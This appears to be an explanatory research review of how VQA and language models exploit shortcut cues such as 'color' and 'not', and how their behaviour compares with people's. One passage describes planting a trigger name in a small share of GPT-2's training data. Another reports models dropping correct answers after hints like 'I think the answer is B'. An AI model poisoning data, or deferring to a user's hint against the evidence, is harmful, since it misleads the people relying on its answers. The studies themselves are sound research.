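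On VQA v2, two networks changed their answers about 64% of the time when given a random photograph and about 89% of the time when given a random question. These figures suggest that the networks attend more to text than to images, although Elazar and colleagues write the opposite. Some of the unchanged answers are legitimate, since "no" can be right for two different photographs.

The swap can also miss a shortcut. A network that answers "follows" whenever two texts share many words would pass, because random pairs share few. Training can also raise the score without much understanding. After Elazar and colleagues added random pairs to T5-large's training data, the network changed its answer 99.7% of the time, up from 71.5%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. It may have stopped relying on the sentence alone, or it may only have learned to recognise unrelated pairs.

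### Should one word ever predict the answer?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a stricter view of the data. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the answer. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive film review, because its effect depends on the words around it, as in "not amazing" or a sarcastic remark. Formally, if x_i means that word i is present and there are |Y| possible answers, then for every answer y

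p(y | x_i) = 1 / |Y|

To test whether a word violates this condition, they compare its observed share of one answer, p̂, with the share p₀ expected without a cue, over the n times it occurs:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

In ARCT's training set, for example, "not" pointed to the right warrant in about 520 of 800 cases, or 65%. With p₀ = 0.5, the numerator is 0.15 and the denominator is √(0.25/800), or about 0.018, so z is about 8.5. Gardner and colleagues set a threshold equivalent to a z of about 5 for SNLI, so that chance would rarely produce even one false alarm among its 28,000 different words. "Not" would pass that threshold easily. In ARCT's test set, it pointed to the right warrant in only 52% of 342 items, which gives a z of about 0.8.

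The result depends on how often a word occurs as well as on how unevenly it is split between answers. A word that pointed to the right warrant in 13 of 20 items would have the same 65% share as "not", but a z of only 1.3. For a word with 62,500 occurrences, a share of 51% is enough to reach a z of 5. In SNLI, the test therefore flags many common words that look harmless, such as "for", "to" and "near".

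Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove such cues. Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who starts from balanced examples but discards a fraction r of those in which a word goes with the "wrong" answer. Of the remaining examples that contain the word, a share of 1/(2 − r) have the other answer. For "not" to point to the right warrant 65% of the time, ARCT's writers would have had to discard about 46% of the items in which it pointed to the wrong one. A larger dataset built with the same habit would have the same 65%, and the test would detect it with more certainty.

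To see whether networks pick up the cues in the data, Gardner and colleagues gave a trained network one word at a time, with no other text. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the network's confidence in their label by 8 to 15 points on SNLI, but by only 2 points on a much smaller dataset. This test has the same design and weakness as the "color" test, and they concede that a network may treat a word differently in a sentence.

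Other researchers doubt that removing every such cue is possible or desirable. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a dataset of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so Gardner and colleagues' condition holds. But a network can memorise the four pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding every phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn.

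ARCT has the same problem. Niven and Kao report that networks trained on mirrored items still score above chance by matching words in the claims with words in the warrants. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are worth learning. A reader who lacks context needs a default assumption, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, even though the assumption is sometimes wrong.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that Gardner and colleagues' condition treats different kinds of words alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict praise. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. A word can also affect the answer without predicting it. If exactly half of all positive and half of all negative reviews contained a negation, neither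 "not" nor "amazing" would predict anything alone, though changing either would reverse the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that statistics cannot identify the harmful cues without knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words on which it partly depends.

Deleting "not" from a warrant can turn the right answer into the wrong one, so a network that changes its choice after the deletion may be doing what a careful reader would do.

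### Evidence from inside networks

Some researchers look for the rule in a network's internal activity. Ben-Levi and colleagues did this by training classifiers to recognise mirages, which are answers that a vision-language model also gives without the image. They had a language model reword each question four times so that the classifiers could not rely only on the question's topic. They kept questions where one wording led to a mirage and another led the vision-language model, when it was not given the image, to reply that it couldn't see an image.

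On the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, classifiers using the models' internal activity were right 75% of the time for a small model and 72% for a large one, where guessing would give 50%. A program that only counted words in the responses reached 62% and 59%, so the internal activity contained information that the word counts did not. On another medical benchmark, though, the classifier for the small model reached 68% and word counts alone reached 67%.

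A different classifier reached 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD using the difference between the model's activity with and without the image. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the labels depend on how the model answered without the image, and the activity during that answer probably contains much of the information needed to predict them.

These classifiers also share the main limitation of the question-only VQA network. Each is newly trained on part of the available information, so its success shows that that part contains the information needed, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

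*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used similar classifiers on pictures in which the number of things differs from the familiar number. When two Qwen models wrongly gave the familiar number, the classifiers could recover the correct one from an earlier layer in 49.8% of cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger. Later layers then favored the familiar number. If the model itself used the correct number in the earlier layer, a wrong answer that matches the language prior does not show that the model failed to process the image.

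Changing a network's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a cue in film reviews and followed it through GPT-2, an early language model. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones, changing about 0.3% of the training set. Accuracy fell by an average of 33 points when a test review contained the name linked to the opposite sentiment.

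They then replaced the activity in parts of the network with the activity those parts produced for a random name. The cue's effect ran mainly through a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and these picked up the actor's name and pushed the network towards a label. Copying the activity along this path into reviews with a random name reproduced 57% to 69% of the cue's effect.

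Switching the heads off cut the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on positive reviews rose by 18.5 points when they contained the misleading name and fell by 8.3 when they contained the helpful one. It hardly changed on reviews with the original names, so the heads were not needed for judging ordinary reviews.

Eshuijs and colleagues knew which word was the cue, so they could also check attribution methods against it. LIME and a new method that uses the attention heads both separated the planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients, the method that selected "color".

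Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a comparable path in recent language models. The cues were hints in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", that made models abandon a right answer. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their activity without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these changes, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In a fourth, larger model, the effect was spread over more heads. The result may not apply to words like "not", because the models did not have to learn the hints from a dataset with lopsided labels.

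The same method can show that an answer does depend on the image. *Gaze Heads* (2026) identified 100 of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that follow the part of a picture the model is describing. Redirecting them to another part changed the model's answer to match that part 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting other heads, chosen at random, did not have this effect.

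Single-word cues can also mislead researchers who study a network's internals. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a feature that seems to represent reasoning may respond only to a word like "wait", which is common in written reasoning. None of these studies examined "color" in a VQA network or "not" in a BERT trained on ARCT. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) describes a way to trace negation with matched affirmative and negated texts, and researchers could adapt it to pairs of warrants.

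### What would show reliance on a single word

A convincing demonstration of a network's rule would use the network as originally trained and give it complete, natural inputs. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that meet these conditions. Invariance tests change something that should not affect the answer, and sensitivity tests make the smallest change that should reverse it. A network that relies on one word should fail an invariance test that changes that word and a sensitivity test that leaves it in place.

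A researcher could move "not" from one warrant to the other without changing what either means. "The old bridge is not safe" becomes "The old bridge is unsafe", and the opposing "The old bridge is safe" becomes "The old bridge is not unsafe". A network that follows the argument should keep its choice, while one that follows "not" should switch. Because "not unsafe" is awkward, the researcher would also need equally awkward rewordings that leave "not" where it was. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same principle to AI judges that look for errors in a record of events, moving one cue and leaving the error in place.

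To test the word "color", one could ask "What shade is the bus?", which should still get a colour, and "How many color pencils are on the desk?", which should get a number. Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the closest existing test when they put phrases before complete questions, because the right answers stayed the same and they had control phrases for comparison.

The researcher would need to count how often answers follow the moved word in a random sample of items, rather than in a few striking examples, and subtract how often answers change under control rewordings. The test would then need to be repeated for other common words and for several training runs, since BERT's runs on ARCT differed so much that a single one could mislead.

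Finally, the researcher could block the path inside BERT that carries the influence of "not", as Eshuijs and colleagues did for actors' names in another network. If BERT relies on the word, its accuracy should then fall on items where only the right warrant contains it, rise where only the wrong one does, and stay about the same where both or neither do.

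## Whether the learned rules resemble human ones

Several research groups have given people the same incomplete questions as the networks. When the picture is missing, people do worse.

### People guessing without the picture

Agrawal and colleagues asked three online workers to answer each VQA question without seeing its photograph. The guesses scored 40.81%, against 48 to 50% for networks trained on questions alone. On yes/no questions, people scored 67.60%, slightly less than a program that always answers "yes". The table compares people with a network, in percent, for some common question openings:

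| Opening | People, question only | Network, question only | People, with photograph | Network, with photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What color | 28.71 | 33.37 | 86.06 | 43.53 |
| How many | 30.45 | 43.78 | 86.32 | 40.33 |
| Is there | 72.48 | 86.50 | 96.43 | 86.37 |
| Where | 11.09 | 16.21 | 43.56 | 23.49 |
| Why | 11.80 | 16.24 | 21.50 | 13.94 |

The networks had trained on hundreds of thousands of VQA questions, so they had learned how often each answer is right in this dataset. Workers answering without the photographs had to rely on what they knew about the world, which is a poor guide to "Is there" questions because people had mostly asked them about things they could see. Agrawal and colleagues found that people's answers without the photographs were distributed quite differently from their answers with them, for colours, numbers and even yes/no questions.

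Knowing the answer frequencies wouldn't have been enough for the workers to close the gap. Suppose the answer to a type of question is "2" in 40% of cases, "1" in 30%, "3" in 20% and "4" in 10%. A network that always says "2" gets 40% right. A group of people who guess in these proportions gets 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30%. Because only an exact match counted, it also helped the network to choose from the 1,000 most common answers, while the workers wrote theirs freely.

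Malinowski and colleagues found a larger gap on DAQUAR, the dataset of indoor photographs. In their results table, people scored 7.34% without the photographs and the question-only network scored 17.15%. (Their text reports the human score as 7.86%, but the table lists that figure for an older system.) With the photographs, people scored 50.20% and the best network scored 19.43%.

The photograph helped people much more than it helped the network. On "what color" questions, it raised people's scores by 57 points and the network's by 10. On "how many" questions, it raised people's scores by 56 points and lowered the network's by 3. This difference is more informative than the guessing scores, which are weak evidence of whether people or the network understand the questions better.

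Agrawal and colleagues also estimated that their best network performs as well as a child of 4.74 years. They based this on workers' judgments of how old a person must be to answer each question, and did not test any children. The estimate therefore reflects how hard the questions seemed to adults, not whether the network answers them as a young child would.

### People choosing between warrants

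Habernal and colleagues drew 100 random items from the test set of ARCT, the argument task, and had 173 online workers answer ten each. The workers also reported their education, their formal training in reasoning (none, some or extensive), and how familiar they were with each topic.

The 173 participants averaged 79.8%, including those with extensive training, who averaged 90.9%. People often mistakenly quote 79.8% as the score of untrained people. Scores rose with training, so participants without any must have averaged less than that, and BERT's best run, at 77.0%, may have matched them.

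Education made almost no difference to scores, and in nearly all groups neither did familiarity with the topic. This fits the idea that people followed the arguments, because someone who just picked the truer warrant should do better on familiar topics. But each person answered only ten questions, so individual scores were noisy. If everyone had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the actual standard deviation was 16.

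BERT's best run and an ordinary person scored about the same on the original items. BERT's accuracy fell to chance when Niven and Kao reversed the claims, but nobody seems to have tested people on the reversed items.

### Two words left of a question

In their 2018 study, Feng and colleagues gave people the few words that a network needed to keep its answer. They had found these words by input reduction, which deletes the least important word again and again while the answer holds. The importance of a word x_i in a question x is the drop in the network's confidence without it:

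importance of x_i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i)

Here y is the network's answer to the full question and f is its confidence in that answer. In practice, the program estimates importance from gradients, which is faster, and tries deleting words in several orders to find the shortest remaining question.

One example uses a network that answers questions about a text. The passage mentions two football teams. The Panthers practised at San Jose State's facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. The network gave the right answer, Stanford University, at every step:

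| Question | Confidence in where the answer starts |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 |

After the first deletion, a person can no longer answer the question because it doesn't identify the team, but the network's confidence rose slightly.

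For VQA, Feng and colleagues kept the photographs and used the same network design as in the "color" study. Most VQA questions have four to ten words. The reduced questions averaged 2.3 words, and the network's confidence tended to be even higher on them than on the full questions.

They then showed one group of workers the full versions of 200 questions that the network had answered correctly, and another group the reduced versions. People's accuracy was 76.11% on the full questions and 40.60% on the reduced ones. The network scored 100% on both because the researchers had chosen only questions it answered correctly, and the program had deleted words only when the network's answer stayed the same. If the program had instead deleted words only when a person's answer stayed the same, that person would have scored 100%, and the network would probably have failed on some of the reduced questions.

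The experiment still shows that the network did not need the words a person needs. Feng and colleagues attribute this to its training, which never required it to give low confidence. They trained it further to spread its confidence over many answers when given a reduced question. Afterwards the reduced questions were longer, averaging 2.87 words, and people answered 51.85% of them correctly. "What color is the flower?", which had shrunk to "flower?", now shrank only to "What color is flower?" The network's accuracy on full questions hardly changed (61.54%, down from 61.61%). Further training on randomly shortened questions had no such benefit, so it mattered which words were removed.

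### Where people and networks look

Researchers can also check whether networks with attention give the most weight to the same parts of a photograph that people choose. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed workers a blurred photograph with a question and its answer. The workers sharpened parts of the image by rubbing the mouse over them. They were told to sharpen as few regions as possible, but enough for someone else to answer the question.

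To check the results, the researchers showed the partly sharpened photographs to other people, who answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for the original photographs. The sharpened regions therefore contained nearly everything a person needed. Accuracy was 75.2% when the workers sharpening the photographs did not know the answer. These workers sometimes stopped too early, for instance after finding two of three players.

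Das and colleagues divided each photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and ranked the cells by how much attention a person or a network gave them. A correlation of 1 between two rankings means they are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Compared with people's maps | All questions | Questions where people looked away from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| The network with attention from the half-question test | 0.264 | 0.114 |
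| A model of where people look when they have no task | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

Overall, a model that doesn't use the question predicts where people look much better than the VQA networks do. But it mostly predicts the centre of the picture, and a map that simply favours the centre has a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps. On questions where people looked elsewhere, the model fails to predict where they looked, while the better VQA network's maps still weakly resemble the human ones.

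The low correlations suggest that the networks used different regions of the image than people did, which fits how little the photograph helped them. But this isn't proof, because the two kinds of map come from different tasks. The workers knew the answer and marked regions for someone else, while the networks had to produce the answer. Das and colleagues also point out that many different regions can be enough to answer a question. For "What animal is present in the picture?", any area that includes the cat will do.

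### Rules that suit the data

Niven and Kao concluded from the test with reversed claims that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* takes the more lenient view that a network's habits are in some sense correct if they match its training data. The paper calls networks "stubborn", but says it uses such adjectives only to make the findings easy to grasp and does not claim that the networks are like people.

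A short calculation supports this view. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer depends on two factors:

P(answer | image, question) ∝ P(image | answer, question) × P(answer | question)

The last factor is the language prior. Suppose 90% of the bananas people ask about are yellow and 10% are green, and a photograph shows a green one. For someone who sees it clearly, the image might be 100 times as likely if the banana is green as if it is yellow. Green then gets a weight of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and yellow gets 0.9, so the answer is "green", with 92% probability. For a network that extracts little from images, the ratio might be only 3. Green then gets 0.3 and yellow still gets 0.9, so the answer is "yellow", with 75% probability. The person and the network apply the same rule, and a person looking through frosted glass would also say "yellow".

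This defence applies only to a network that interpreted the photographs poorly. The usual answers were the right choice for such a network, but nothing in the data required that weakness. People reach 83.30% on VQA with the photographs, so a network that used them better would have scored higher.

*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* reports that the 2015 network answered wrongly when asked the colour of green traffic cones. Its training images had included green objects, but all the cones in them were orange. A person would easily combine the two ideas. Across the validation questions, the networks did worse the more the right answer differed from the answers to similar training questions (the correlation was −0.62 for two networks and −0.47 for MCB). These correlations don't show whether the networks cannot combine what they have learned, or whether they recognise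 images poorly and fall back on familiar answers.

Learning the cue "not" also suited ARCT's training data. People had the further advantage of being told what the task was, while BERT got only labelled examples. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about their stars and moons, since nothing in the training pictures alone showed that a network should go by shape.

### Rats, students and networks

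Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcuts are common to animals, people and machines. They report a fellow researcher's story about rats that learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using the colours of the walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats lost the ability.

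One human example is a student who memorises a history chapter the night before a multiple-choice exam and gets a better grade than a classmate who tried to understand the material. The grade alone would not show how he did it, but his answer to an essay question probably would.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" adapts a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1903 that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. The paper's version for machines is never to credit a network with an advanced ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result.

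The advice works well for BERT on ARCT. It works less well for the word "color", because always naming the most common colour would probably have scored lower than the network did. It fails for RoBERTa, which did far better on rewritten captions than a word-counting program. "Adequately" therefore has to mean that someone has run the shortcut by itself and compared its score with the network's.

Networks may resemble rats and students in this comparison but still differ from them in degree. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but their recognition worsens much less than that of networks when those surroundings are missing. A student who crams for one exam can usually study differently for the next, whereas a trained network must be retrained.

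People can also judge machines too strictly. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do. Nobody concluded that the human participants in the ARCT test did not understand arguments, even though they got a fifth of the items wrong.

### The same constraints for both sides

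Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when a difference in behaviour reveals a difference in ability. He borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support, but they still drop their toys because they lack the motor control to show what they know.

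The distinction can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that the ability itself was missing.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair. Researchers can place human limits on the machine, place the machine's limits on people, or adapt the task to each.

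Firestone's example of limiting people concerns patterns that look like noise, which image networks confidently label "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". People would never say that unprompted. But the networks must choose a label from a fixed list, and when he and a colleague made people do the same, their choices agreed with the networks' more often than chance would predict. The VQA network that answered "very" to the question about speaking bricks also had to choose from a fixed list. One would want to see what people choose from that list before calling the network's answer inhuman.

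His example of adapting the task applies closely to input reduction. One study found that people can recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly once the patch shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches. This seemed to be a deep difference, but the researchers had chosen the patches for people. When another team chose patches for networks, the networks' accuracy dropped just as suddenly. Feng and colleagues did the reverse of the first study, choosing words for a network and then testing people on them.

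The comparison of guessing scores on VQA also fails Firestone's test, this time because it puts people at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would let people study thousands of VQA questions with their answers and then choose from the network's list of possible answers. They would presumably learn to say "2" and "yes" more often, and much of the networks' lead might disappear.

Putting people and the network under equal constraints would explain less of the gap between them on the photographs. The answer list is a smaller obstacle there because it covers most of the answers people gave. But the network received only a compressed description of the image, which limited its input much as poor eyesight would, so a fair test would show people equally degraded pictures.

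The comparison is fairer on ARCT, because people and BERT both read the text and choose between the same two warrants. Even without training on ARCT and its cues, BERT did little better than guessing on the reversed items. This resembles the one difference between people and networks that Firestone thinks remains after a fair comparison. Nine image networks were at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, and neither eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain that failure. The evidence for BERT is a little weaker, since the test without training was crude and there is no human score on the reversed items.

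### People and current models

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (November 2026) comes close to the comparison Firestone recommends. In the study, 207 people learned to sort pictures of bugs into two classes. The bugs differed in body pattern, antennae and wing shape, with two versions of each. Some bugs followed a rule and others were exceptions to it. For each participant, the researchers trained a small network on the same bugs in the same order, over five blocks of 48 trials. Both the people and the networks were biased towards simple rules.

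This makes it harder to treat a preference for simple cues as unique to machines. However, the networks were tiny and the task had only eight different bugs, so the result doesn't show that people would pick up a cue like "not" from 1,210 arguments.

For larger models, it matters more whether they correct a guess when the evidence contradicts it. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) gives the example of asking which tall animal in a picture has the longest neck. People also think of a giraffe, but they change their answer if the picture shows an elephant or a camel with an even longer neck.

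Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, measured how often 24 models fail to do this. They collected 4,500 questions, each with four answer options, about pictures of unusual but possible scenes. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models they tried answered 114.

The researchers first asked each model every question without the picture and kept only the questions it got wrong. They then added the picture and counted how often the model repeated its wrong answer. GPT-5.5 repeated it in 26% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%. The smallest open model did so in 72%.

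When these models answer wrongly with the picture, they nearly always repeat the answer they would give without it. GPT-5.5 answered 70% of these questions correctly with the picture and 30% wrongly. Its repeated answers, 26% of the total, make up about 87% of its errors, whereas random errors among the three wrong options would give 33%. The 26% is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, but that comparison ignores how few errors the model made.

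Ma and colleagues' averages suggest that larger models do better in this respect, although the researchers write that they do not. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate falls from 52% for the smallest model to 30% for the largest, and the largest model in each of the other families also does much better than the smallest. One model did worse when asked to reason step by step, with its rate rising from 43% to 48%.

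The reported results include no human score alongside the models' scores. Reviewers checked that each picture clearly supports one answer, so people would probably do well, but a careful reviewer works under different conditions from a model that answers once.

Models seem to follow the evidence more reliably with text. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) asked three language models to label facts about people described in a passage. When the passage contradicted what a model had learned about a famous person, none of the models fell back on memory. When the passage didn't mention the person's occupation, one model was 17 percentage points more likely to fill in the remembered occupation for a famous name than for an invented one. A person told to label only what the text says might well make the same mistake, since knowing that someone is an actor is hard to ignore.

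Models differ most in what they do when they have no evidence. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) removed the X-rays from questions about whether a scan shows a particular finding. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of them, as a radiologist presumably would. Given a photograph of a cat instead of the X-ray, it replied 1,562 times that it could not answer because there was no chest. Mistral-Small-4-119B answered without the image and kept 86% of its correct answers. It said "yes" to only 1.6% of the questions, so it was giving almost the same answer every time, like the program that always says "yes" to VQA questions.
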